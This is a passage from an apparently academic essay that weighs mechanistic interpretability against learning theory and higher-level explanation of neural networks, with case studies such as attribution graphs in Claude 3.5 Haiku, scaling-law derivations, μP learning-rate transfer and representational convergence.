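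*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the best-known result of this method. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One unit in their autoencoder became active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in any of several languages or showed a picture of it. The unit reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. They also found millions of other units, many of which stood for abstract properties.

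The bridge unit passed what Craver calls an activation experiment and a stimulation experiment. But Craver and colleagues also require the two experiments to cover an overlapping range, and stimulation at ten times the unit's normal maximum is far outside the range of normal activation. The stimulation experiment therefore shows that the unit can control what the model writes about, but is weaker evidence of what the unit contributes in ordinary use.

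Researchers must also choose how many units the second network has, and this affects which features they find. With more units, one general feature is often replaced by several specific ones, which is known as **feature splitting**. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that another Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completed with the word "during". Using a method related to sparse autoencoders, they found no unit that was active on all twelve. The more units they trained, the more specific each one tended to be.

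Williams and colleagues suggest that such differences only reflect levels of description. This is plausible for "during", since the model may produce the word for different reasons in different contexts. It is less plausible for feature absorption, where a specific unit takes over some of a general unit's cases. Absorption may leave a unit for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles, a category that no level of description requires. The penalty encourages this because it is smaller for one active unit than for two. Absorption is therefore a fault in the method, and it doesn't show that the model lacks a general feature for American cities.

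### Tracing one answer through a language model

To find out how features interact, Ameisen and colleagues built a **replacement model**, which keeps a language model's attention layers but replaces its layers of ordinary units with a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder has many units, few of which are active at once. But it learns to predict a layer's output rather than to rebuild the layer's activations, and each unit can contribute to several later layers.

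The replacement model performs a good deal worse than the original. For a small 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million units predicted the same next word, or piece of a word, as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easiest words. The average error in rebuilding the layers' outputs was about 11.5 per cent for the small model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even with 30 million units for Haiku. Small errors in early layers also grow as later layers build on them.

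To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction, called an error node, at every layer and copy the original model's pattern of attention. The replacement then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is no evidence that the replacement works in the same way.

Next, researchers calculate how much each unit contributes to every later one. For example, a unit with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to another unit contributes 2 to it. The contributions form an **attribution graph**, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A program removes the less important connections, and the researchers group similar units by hand. Finally, they test the resulting account by changing activations in the original model.

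*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Haiku. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, units for Dallas activated units for Texas, and the word "capital" activated units that favour naming a capital. The Texas units and the capital units together led to "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to the answer.

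The researchers then suppressed the Dallas units in the original model. The Texas units became less active, the units for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the units for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also replaced the Texas activity with California activity, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

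These results are good evidence that Haiku identifies the state as an intermediate step. The swap is a kind of interchange intervention, and the graph predicted its result. The researchers had also labelled and grouped the units before they ran the experiments, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

### The unexplained remainder

Lindsey and colleagues judged that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Anthropic also acknowledges that the method captures only part of the computation on short, simple prompts.

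Error nodes contain some of what is missing. In one representative graph from the 18-layer model, units accounted for about 80 per cent of the inputs to nodes, weighted by importance, and error nodes for the rest. The figure was 61 per cent by a stricter measure, which counts only the influence on the answer that starts at the prompt and not at an error node. Ameisen and colleagues also asked Haiku for malware, scrambling the spelling of the request, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

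The method also leaves out how attention works. Haiku correctly chose 1945, option B, when asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865. The graph attributes this choice to units that are active on option B, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The researchers searched by hand and found three units that seem to mark correct answers in multiple-choice questions, but could only guess at how attention uses them.

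The graph may also contain errors about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the replacement model and the original and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more with each further layer. This may be partly because a transcoder unit can skip layers. When each layer had its own transcoder, units for Copenhagen and units for Denmark activated each other in a long chain. The cross-layer version reduced such chains to a single step. If the original model contains the chain, the cross-layer version gives the right answer through the wrong causal relations and so fails condition (b) of Kaplan and Craver's 3M constraint.

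None of these gaps shows that the model lacks parts. The researchers never tried to decompose attention, and the error shrank when they trained more units, as one would expect if many features were still missing. But the improvement also slowed. The remaining error could consist of rare features or of activity that no list of separate features would capture, and we cannot tell which from its size alone.

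Kästner and Crook recommended mechanistic interpretability over methods that explain one output at a time, but an attribution graph also explains only one output. Ameisen and colleagues tried to find connections that hold for every prompt, but they found many strong connections between units that are never active together, and these have no effect. They had more success when they restricted the search to a single task, adding two numbers below 100.

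### Several mechanisms for one task

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The other estimates that the total is somewhere around 92. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the units for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the estimate and added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the units for the final 9, it answered 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would have given 92, so this interpretation isn't exact.

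The researchers explain an intermediate step in the paths mathematically. A unit adds up its inputs before applying its fixed function, so its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same sum as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are both positive, at least one of the other two must be positive as well, even though neither 1 + 3 nor 2 + 4 equals 5. So no unit can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The model first needs units for particular combinations, such as a 6 with a 9. Like the proof that no single unit can detect disagreement, this argument holds for any network built from such units, however it was trained.

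Parallel mechanisms seem to be common. Haiku had a shortcut for Dallas as well as the step through Texas. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as combining general principles with cruder rules of thumb. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that researchers have found many separate groups of components that do exactly the same thing. They have also found models that use different procedures for slight variations of one task, for no apparent reason.

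This makes explanations longer but is compatible with decomposition. Both paths in the addition example have parts with recognisable functions, and suppressing one path left the other mostly intact. However, the assumption that each task has one mechanism fails. An explanation that covers only the tidier path may describe that path accurately but predict the model's errors badly.

### Components that compensate

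Researchers have also found what Quanta Magazine calls "emergent self-repair": after they switch off one part of a model, other parts change their behaviour and take over its job. A network with two units is enough to show the problem this causes:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − h₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

If x is 3, then h₁ is 3, h₂ is 0 and the output is 3. If a researcher holds only h₁ at zero, h₂ rises to 3 and the output is still 3. Holding only h₂ at zero changes nothing, because it is already 0. Holding both at zero changes the output to 0, so a researcher who ran only the first two ablations might wrongly conclude that neither unit matters.

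Removing a part may have no effect even if the part matters, as when a person loses one of two kidneys. Here the units are easy to describe, since h₁ does the job and h₂ is its backup. Self-repair therefore counts against testing parts by ablating them one at a time. It also counts against atomism, but not against Burnston's contextualism, because what h₂ does depends on whether h₁ is working.

The remedy is to ablate parts in combination, but this soon becomes impractical. A model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs to test, and testing pairs may not be enough, because a backup may have its own backup.

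### Circuits that are too hard to find

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, count a subset of a network's units as a circuit only if it is minimal. The obvious way to find the smallest circuit is to test every subset. Twenty units have about a million subsets, 40 have about a trillion, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

In 2024 Federico Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the problem are computationally intractable, which limits how much of this work a cleverer search could be expected to avoid. No known method solves every case of these versions in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Some versions remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough, but Adolfi and colleagues also identified more modest ones that a computer can solve efficiently.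 Williams and colleagues cite this work among the significant critiques of mechanistic interpretability.

If most computer scientists are right, the proofs rule out an efficient method of finding the smallest circuit that is guaranteed to work on every network. They don't rule out the circuits themselves, and a smallest circuit exists whenever any circuit does the task. Trained networks may be easier than the worst case, just as Simon's thief can open a safe quickly if its dials click. Nanda and colleagues did not have to search through subsets of 512 units, because the waves in the activations showed which units belonged together. In the network for multiplication, no such pattern was visible until someone thought to reorder the numbers.

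## Mathematical theories of how networks learn and perform

Researchers can predict some facts about a neural network without finding any of its circuits. For example, they can estimate how far its loss would fall if it were trained on ten times as much data, much as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such results are the beginnings of a general theory, which it calls **learning mechanics**.

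### The physics of learning

Learning mechanics would describe how gradients move a network's weights during training, much as mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects through space. Simon and colleagues point out that nothing in this process is hidden, since engineers know the design, the data, the loss and the rule for changing the weights. The process is still difficult to understand because all of these interact in complex ways.

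They therefore look for laws about coarse quantities, such as the loss averaged over many examples, rather than trying to follow every weight. They want numerical predictions that an experiment could refute. They also care more about accuracy for typical networks than about guarantees for the worst case, which the proofs about finding circuits addressed.

One such quantity is sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Take a single weight w with a loss of kw²/2, so that the gradient is kw and the curvature is k. The **learning rate**, η, sets the size of each step of gradient descent, and a step multiplies w by 1 − ηk. If η is 0.1 and k is 15, the factor is −0.5 and w shrinks towards 0. If k is 25, the factor is −1.5 and w swings further from 0 with every step. The boundary is at k = 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers train real networks on the whole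 dataset at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. The swings push the weights towards regions where the loss is less curved, which keeps training from breaking down.

Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will become the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as its biology. They expect the two fields to help each other. For instance, theorists could work out when a network should represent features as directions, and interpretability researchers could supply phenomena for the theorists to explain.

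### Scaling laws

The best-known laws of this kind relate a network's loss to its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. When data is the bottleneck, the law has the form

L = L∞ + A P^(−α)

where P is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, L∞ is the loss that no amount of data would remove, and A and α are constants. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, give values of α of about 0.185 for a collection of simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. The table shows how much of the removable loss, L − L∞, is left after an increase in data.

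| Increase in data | Left with α = 0.185 | Left with α = 0.141 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 88% | 91% |
| 10 times | 65% | 72% |
| 100 times | 43% | 52% |
| 1,000 times | 28% | 38% |

Halving the removable loss takes about 42 times as much data for the stories and 136 times as much for Wikipedia.

No variable in this law stands for a unit, a feature or a circuit. Kaplan and Craver would presumably call it a phenomenal model, like Balmer's formula for the light from hydrogen. By Woodward's standard, it still helps explain why one network has a lower loss than another trained on less data. But it can't explain why the loss follows a power law or why α has the value it does.

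Theorists have variously attributed the power law to the number of dimensions along which the data varies, to superposition, and to power laws within the tasks themselves. All of these explanations predict a power law, so a good fit to one is weak evidence for any of them. Hodgkin and Huxley had the same problem with the particles they imagined in the membrane. Predicting the exponent is a harder test, and Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet do so reliably across realistic settings.

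Cagnetta and colleagues have derived it for the case where data is the bottleneck:

1. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β).
2. A sample of P tokens measures such links with a random error of about 1/√P. A network can therefore detect them only up to a distance that grows as P^(1/(2β)).
3. The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards its minimum as n^(−γ).
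4. If the network soon learns to use all the context within reach, its removable loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For the stories, β is about 0.88 and γ about 0.325, so the exponent, γ/(2β), is about 0.185. Doubling the data extends the usable context by 48 per cent, which lowers the removable loss by 12 per cent. The researchers did not fit the exponent to the learning curves, and it agreed well with the curves of the transformers they trained.

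The derivation makes it possible to predict what would happen if the statistics of language were different; the law alone is not enough for this. For example, if links between distant words faded twice as fast and γ stayed the same, α would halve, and halving the removable loss would take about 1,800 times as much data. Like efficient-coding explanations of the visual cortex, this explanation depends heavily on statistics of the world outside the network. The fourth step is about the network, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks, but it describes how fast the network learns rather than what each of its parts does.

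Their evidence comes from small models that could use a few dozen tokens of context, whereas the largest models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 or more. They also had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models, because most long sequences of words are too rare to count, though models of different designs gave similar values. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) instead derives a scaling law from the regular decline in frequency from common to rare words, but leaves the numerical values of the exponents to a more complete theory. Engineers still have to measure the exponent for a large commercial model.

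### Why networks learn some things first

A scaling law relates what goes into training to what comes out. In **deep linear networks**, theorists can also follow the weights in between. The units of such a network only add up their weighted inputs, without applying a further function to the total. The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output, so that y = w₂w₁x. Suppose the right output is s times the input, and write u for the product w₂w₁. Gradient descent changes w₁ in proportion to w₂(s − u), and w₂ in proportion to w₁(s − u). If the two weights start out equal, it follows that

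τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ sets the speed of learning. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derives this equation for much larger linear networks with suitable starting weights. Each pattern in the data has its own copy of the equation, in which s is the strength of the pattern and u is how much of it the network has learned.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates such patterns with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a version of this example, all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each has one property of its own, such as flying. The pattern that separates animals from plants is about 1.73 times as strong as the one that separates the canary from the salmon, because it involves more shared properties. In what follows, the weaker strength is 1 and both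 values of u start at 0.001.

| Time, in units of τ | Animals and plants, two layers of weights | Canary and salmon, two layers | Either pattern, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% learned | 1% | 63% |
| 2 | 37% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 95% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

With two layers, learning a pattern takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), where ε is both the starting value and the error that remains. This gives 4.3 for the stronger pattern and 6.9 for the weaker one, so the time is roughly proportional to 1/s. With one layer, both patterns progress at the same relative rate. The second layer changes this because each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other. Growth is therefore slow while both weights are small and then speeds up, sooner if the pattern is strong.

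Children also generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and their knowledge sometimes changes abruptly after a long period of little change. Saxe and colleagues offer the equation as an explanation of why a learning system might develop this way.

The variables here do correspond to something in the network. The strength s belongs to the data, u is a product of weights, and the equation follows from how each weight affects the growth of the other. If the phenomenon to be explained is learning, the model seems to meet both conditions of the 3M constraint. But u isn't a property of any particular hidden unit. Rotating the hidden activations and adjusting the weights to match leaves every u unchanged. Like the sum of the two units that grow together, u is spread over the parts.

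The equation also explains how a network acquired a capacity, but not how the trained network uses it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly distinguishes how children come to remember past events from how people store memories of them.

It is less clear how much the equation explains about ordinary networks. A linear network with many layers can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, so it could never learn to detect disagreement, just as a single unit couldn't. But a nonlinear network in an earlier simulation also separated animals from plants before birds from fish, and Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions first. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* cautions that the match between linear and nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem. For a large language model, the equation is a how-possibly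 explanation of why learning comes in stages.

### A correct prediction with the wrong reason

Engineers choose a network's learning rate before training it. A rate that is too low slows training, while one that is too high makes it unstable. Trying many rates on a very large model costs too much, so engineers would like to find the best rate on a small model and reuse it on the large one. This fails under standard settings because the best rate falls as the network gets wider, which means having more units in each layer.

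Theorists found a remedy by asking what happens as the width, n, goes to infinity. A hidden unit adds up n inputs. Suppose every input has size 1 and a training step changes every weight by 0.001, with the same sign as its input. The unit's total changes by 0.1 if n is 100, but by 10 if n is 10,000. Dividing the learning rate by n makes the change the same at both widths. The embedding layer's learning rate should stay the same as the width grows, because that layer only looks up a list of numbers for each token and doesn't add across the width.

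These rules are part of the **maximal update parameterization**, or μP. If the theory behind it is right, the best learning rate for one wide network should be close to the best for a wider one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested this on transformers of different widths. The best rate stayed nearly constant under μP but fell with width under standard settings.

The prediction was right, but Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that the assumption behind it holds only briefly. The theory assumes that changes to the weights align with a layer's inputs better than the weights themselves do, by a factor that grows with the square root of the width. In the language models they trained, this factor soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, networks of all widths should change their weights by the same proportion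 at each step, but under μP a network four times as wide as another would change them by only half the proportion that the narrower one does.

**Weight decay**, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, kept the proportions equal. One version of weight decay keeps the proportions as μP prescribes, but with it the learning rate transferred poorly in long runs. The version that works eventually overrides μP. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly gives wide networks a gentler start, and that engineers can get most of the benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually.

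Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, looked for the cause by identifying four differences between μP and standard settings for a transformer and testing all 16 combinations. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate was enough to make the standard settings transfer about as well as μP, and lowering it within μP brought back the instability. These two experiments resemble Craver's stimulation and interference, but they change the training setup rather than a part of the trained network. The two studies attribute transfer to different parts of the training setup, though both find that the original derivation doesn't account for how well transfer works in practice.

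The case supports Kaplan and Craver's premise that a model can predict a phenomenon without explaining it. It is harder to reconcile with their premise that only a model of the causal structure supports control, since engineers used μP to set learning rates for large models even though the reason given for why it works was mostly false. Kaplan and Craver could reply that this control was fragile, because someone who trusted the derivation would have had no reason to expect transfer to depend on the version of weight decay.

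Other conditions limit transfer. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that the best learning rate still depends on the length of training and corrects for this with a cube-root rule, so a run eight times as long needs half the rate. According to *μpscaling small models* (2026), formal proofs of transfer exist only for simple settings. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) notes that even proving that the best rate converges as networks get wider would not be enough, because the rate must converge quickly compared with the network's performance.

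### Do different networks become alike?

If many networks developed the same internal organisation, a theory could explain a great deal without describing any one network. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the **Platonic Representation Hypothesis**, that networks' representations converge as the networks become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. They showed images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The more capable the models were, the more similar their activations seemed.

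In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways in which network size alone raises similarity scores. Wider networks have more dimensions in which similarities can arise by chance. Researchers also usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score, so deeper networks, which have more pairs, have more chances of a high score.

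To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, and redid the comparison each time to see what scores chance could produce. They then rescaled the real scores. If chance rarely gives more than 0.4, for instance, a score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

After this correction, the results depended on the measure. One common measure, which compares the similarities among all the items at once, had its correlation with the language models' ability fall from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for another measure, which counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours both models share. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close neighbours, but not on the distances between items. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also says that the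 link between performance and similarity is limited to the nearest-neighbour measure.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison mixes two questions. The first is whether networks match on close neighbours or on the whole set of items. The second is whether they match on which items are related or on the exact distances between items.

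| | Cat | Dog | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 11 |

In both models, the cat and the dog are nearest neighbours, and so are the car and the lorry. The shortest set of links connecting all four items also runs from cat to dog to car to lorry in both. But the distance between the cat and the dog is half the distance between the car and the lorry in model 1, and three times that distance in model 2. In real models, You and colleagues found that agreement on the shortest set of links survived the correction and generally grew with the models' capacity. When they also required the distances to match, agreement weakened both for close neighbours and for the whole set. So the convergence extends beyond close neighbours, but it mostly concerns which items are related.

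These findings establish a common pattern, but a minimal-model explanation would also have to show why differences in design and training don't affect it, as Ermentrout and Kopell's theorem did for differences in the channels of class I neurons. Simon and colleagues mention proofs that representations converge in deep linear networks and other simplified settings, but no such proof covers the vision and language models in these studies.

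The theory of very wide networks comes closer to a minimal model, though for a different phenomenon. Suppose a network's output is the sum of contributions from 10,000 hidden units, divided by the square root of 10,000. To raise the output by 1, each contribution has to rise by only 0.01. If the sum is divided by 10,000 instead, each contribution has to rise by 1. Theorists call the first case **lazy** because the hidden activations barely change during training. In the second case, called **rich**, they change a lot and can come to represent new features. Simon and colleagues report that as the width goes to infinity, every way of scaling the network that lets it learn without diverging produces one of these two behaviours. The result shows that the scaling matters and many other details do not, which is the kind of demonstration Batterman and Rice ask of a minimal model.

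However, it strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks. Many theorists assume that real networks approximate infinite ones, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made this idea precise or proved it. For the similarity between vision and language models, "universality" is so far an analogy with physics. Simon and colleagues also suggest an analogy with convergent evolution, in which species that face similar problems evolve similar solutions. The evolutionary analogy may fit better if the networks are alike because their data describe the same world.

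### Grokking

The network that learned to add modulo 113 first memorised its training examples and only much later gave the right answers to new ones. Researchers call this delayed jump **grokking**. Nanda and colleagues analysed the finished network's circuit and found that it adds by placing numbers on circles. The circuit alone doesn't explain why the network memorised first, or why it didn't stop at memorising once it got every training example right.

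Those questions are about training. Nanda and colleagues followed the circles through training and found that they developed gradually, well before the jump, which came as weight decay removed what the network had memorised.

A rough calculation shows why weight decay would favour the circles. Suppose that the penalty is 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights, that memorising adds 1 to this sum for every example, and that the circles need a sum of 1,000 however many examples there are. With 3,000 examples, the penalty is 30 for memorising and 10 for the circles, so further training favours the circles even though both methods fit the data. With 500 examples, the penalty for memorising is only 5, so weight decay does not favour the circles.

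The two kinds of explanation support different interventions. Removing a circle from the finished network makes it worse at addition, however it was trained. Changing the weight decay during training may change when or whether the network generalises, but someone with the finished weights can't use this to find out how those weights produce an answer.

Researchers can also study a mechanism and its history together. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes a study of how small language models learn to distinguish the meanings of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In one model, some attention heads (the components that move information between words) began to draw on the word that indicates the meaning, such as "marinated", at about the time the model began to distinguish the meanings. The researchers then disabled such heads at many points in training,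 which made no difference early on but harmed performance later. The harm was only partial, especially in larger models, where other heads did similar work.

Learning mechanics does not address most questions about what one trained model does with a particular input. It can't explain why CLIP classified an apple by the label stuck on it instead of by the fruit, or whether Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies Texas as an intermediate step when it names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. A scaling law predicts average loss over many tokens, and two models with the same average can fail on different questions. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory would be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own. They point out that nobody can write a formula that tells cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it.

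## Whether only higher-level descriptions will do

People who use language models mostly explain them as they explain one another, saying that a model misread the question, knew the answer or was trying to please. Such explanations are **higher-level descriptions**, which describe a system in terms of tasks, algorithms, beliefs or dispositions rather than its smallest parts.

Nearly everyone accepts the weak claim that higher-level descriptions are often the most useful. The strong claim is that only higher-level descriptions will work for a large network, because no account of its parts could explain what it does. Evidence for the weak claim doesn't establish the strong one. For example, a forecaster predicts rain from air pressure without tracking molecules, but physicists can still explain air pressure by what molecules do.

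### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-author Laura Hiscott criticise mechanistic interpretability in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They want less of this research rather than none, so they stop short of the strong claim, but their main argument could support it:

1. The weights of an advanced model, which hold all its abilities, take up terabytes.
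2. People can only grasp and use a far shorter explanation, of perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
3. Nobody is likely to compress the one into the other. If someone could, engineers could probably make the model itself far smaller.
4. A compressed account loses the rare cases, in which no simple rule gives the right answer.
5. Rare cases are often where the risks lie.
6. So an explanation short enough to understand leaves out cases that matter.

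A terabyte is a billion kilobytes, so the compression would indeed be extreme. But these premises don't favour higher-level descriptions. "The model tries to be honest" is shorter than any diagram of a circuit and leaves out at least as many rare cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that complex systems have patterns that only appear at a higher level. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the size of the weights whether such patterns cover the rare cases any better.

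The second premise also fails to distinguish understanding everything a model does from understanding one thing it does. A dictionary is long, but a few sentences explain how people find any word in it. Someone who wants to know why a reader misunderstood a rare word can look up that one entry. Similarly, three steps describe how Nanda and colleagues' network adds any of 12,769 pairs of numbers. As the third premise implies, a programmer could write a much smaller program that does the same, but this is no reason to doubt the three-step explanation.

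Looking up one entry helps only if the entries make sense. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay by Cammarata, offers evidence that they do. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of hidden units in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, have one main job, counting a unit's positive and negative values separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of units interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer designs, and now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for the tangled units in an early image model.

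These figures depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also conclude that units can be described concisely, though they mention a Colorado unit with a rare second use connected with tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would omit that second use, but a slightly longer description would include it.

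Even so, a list of what each unit does isn't yet an explanation. If a model had a million units and describing each one took 20 words, the list would run to 20 million words and still wouldn't show how the units together produce an answer. The complexity argument is therefore a good reason to expect no short account of a whole language model, but it doesn't rule out short accounts of particular capacities or errors.

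### When several mechanisms can do one job

Another argument for the strong claim concerns the number of mechanisms and not their size:

1. A mechanistic explanation of a behaviour describes the mechanism that produces it.
2. In a large language model, several mechanisms can each produce the same behaviour, and the model needs no particular one of them.
3. So the behaviour has no mechanism of its own, and only a description of the task fits every case.

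Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, collect evidence for the second premise, though they don't draw this conclusion. In one study, Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a small circuit that could still do a task with every other connection switched off. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. In twenty searches, they found several circuits with little overlap, and no connection was indispensable.

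The conclusion doesn't follow, because an explanation can describe more than one mechanism. A physiologist explaining how people regulate their blood would describe both kidneys. The explanation of a language model will be longer and messier, but it will still describe the mechanisms.

Leaving them out also has a drawback, since systems that behave alike can diverge on new inputs. Networks A and B agree on all four of their usual cases but disagree when both inputs are 0.5. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give a more serious example in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Engineers use "unlearning" methods to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, in this case knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead, and examining individual units helped them see how. A model that has lost the knowledge and one in which it is only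 hidden may both fail the same exam, so "it doesn't know how to do this" fits the results of both, even though the second model might still reveal the knowledge.

Sometimes one mechanism serves many tasks, which a description of the tasks would also miss. Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle of 12, and researchers expected it to use that circle to work out which month comes eight months after June. According to Queloz and Beckmann, it instead computes 8 + 6 with 28 units in one layer, which also add ordinary numbers, weekdays and hours. These units use circles with periods such as 5 and 20. On the circle of 5, 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19, but on the circle of 20 these numbers all have different positions. Later layers turn 14 into 2, for February. If this is right, damaging those 28 units should impair both the model's answers about months and its ordinary sums, which a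 description of the tasks alone would not predict.

Mechanists also don't insist on explaining a system by its smallest parts. For Craver, a component can have components of its own, so a pattern of activity across thousands of units could qualify. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend **representation engineering**, in which researchers find such patterns and strengthen or suppress them to change how a model behaves. Because this intervenes on something inside the network, a mechanist can welcome it as a search for higher-level components. If the strong claim only means that single units are the wrong place to start, many mechanists could accept it.

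### Why a doctor would ask what a model understands

Queloz and Beckmann offer a better argument that higher-level terms are indispensable, although it doesn't show that we can do without mechanisms. They imagine a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis of a puzzling case. A mathematical description of the model doesn't help, because the same multiplications produce both good diagnoses and absurd ones. A score of 95 per cent on a medical test doesn't show whether the model is right about this case. The doctor could check the model's record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has.

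The doctor therefore needs to know whether the model's answer depends on how the disease, its causes and its symptoms are connected. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this is a question about what the model understands, whether or not the person asking uses that word. They want to answer it based on what happens inside the model.

They take their example from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain on the right side of the abdomen, and asked for one further symptom to check. The model proposed visual disturbances. These are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt hadn't named. In the attribution graph, the path from the prompt to this answer ran through units for preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed those units, the model suggested asking about decreased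 appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis.

This supports the claim that the model connected the symptoms through the disease. Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that it justifies trust only in diagnoses of this type. Their argument does show that someone has to translate between circuits and the questions people ask, and the translation needs evidence from both sides.

### Marr's levels in a language model

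Marr's three levels are hard to apply to neural networks because each level has two plausible readings. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that engineers can already fill in every level, since they understand the chips, wrote the software that multiplies the numbers, and chose the training objective. Yet many abilities of the trained models surprised the engineers.

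| Marr's level | What engineers already know | What they still have to discover |
|---|---|---|
| Computational theory | Training rewards predicting the next token | What the trained model does with a given request, and why |
| Representation and algorithm | The order of the multiplications | The procedure that the weights carry out, such as adding on circles |
| Hardware implementation | How the chips work | Which units carry out the procedure |

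The level a description belongs to also depends on the question. Units implement the addition on circles, but chips implement the units, so a description of the units counts as hardware for one purpose and as an algorithm for another. Marr's scheme is useful for sorting questions but not for answering them.

The description "It adds in tens and then converts to months" becomes more than a phenomenal model when someone finds states that stand for the intermediate sum and shows that swapping them changes the month as predicted. Causal abstraction is a way to test this link between the description and the states.

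### Beliefs, goals and the price of a ticket

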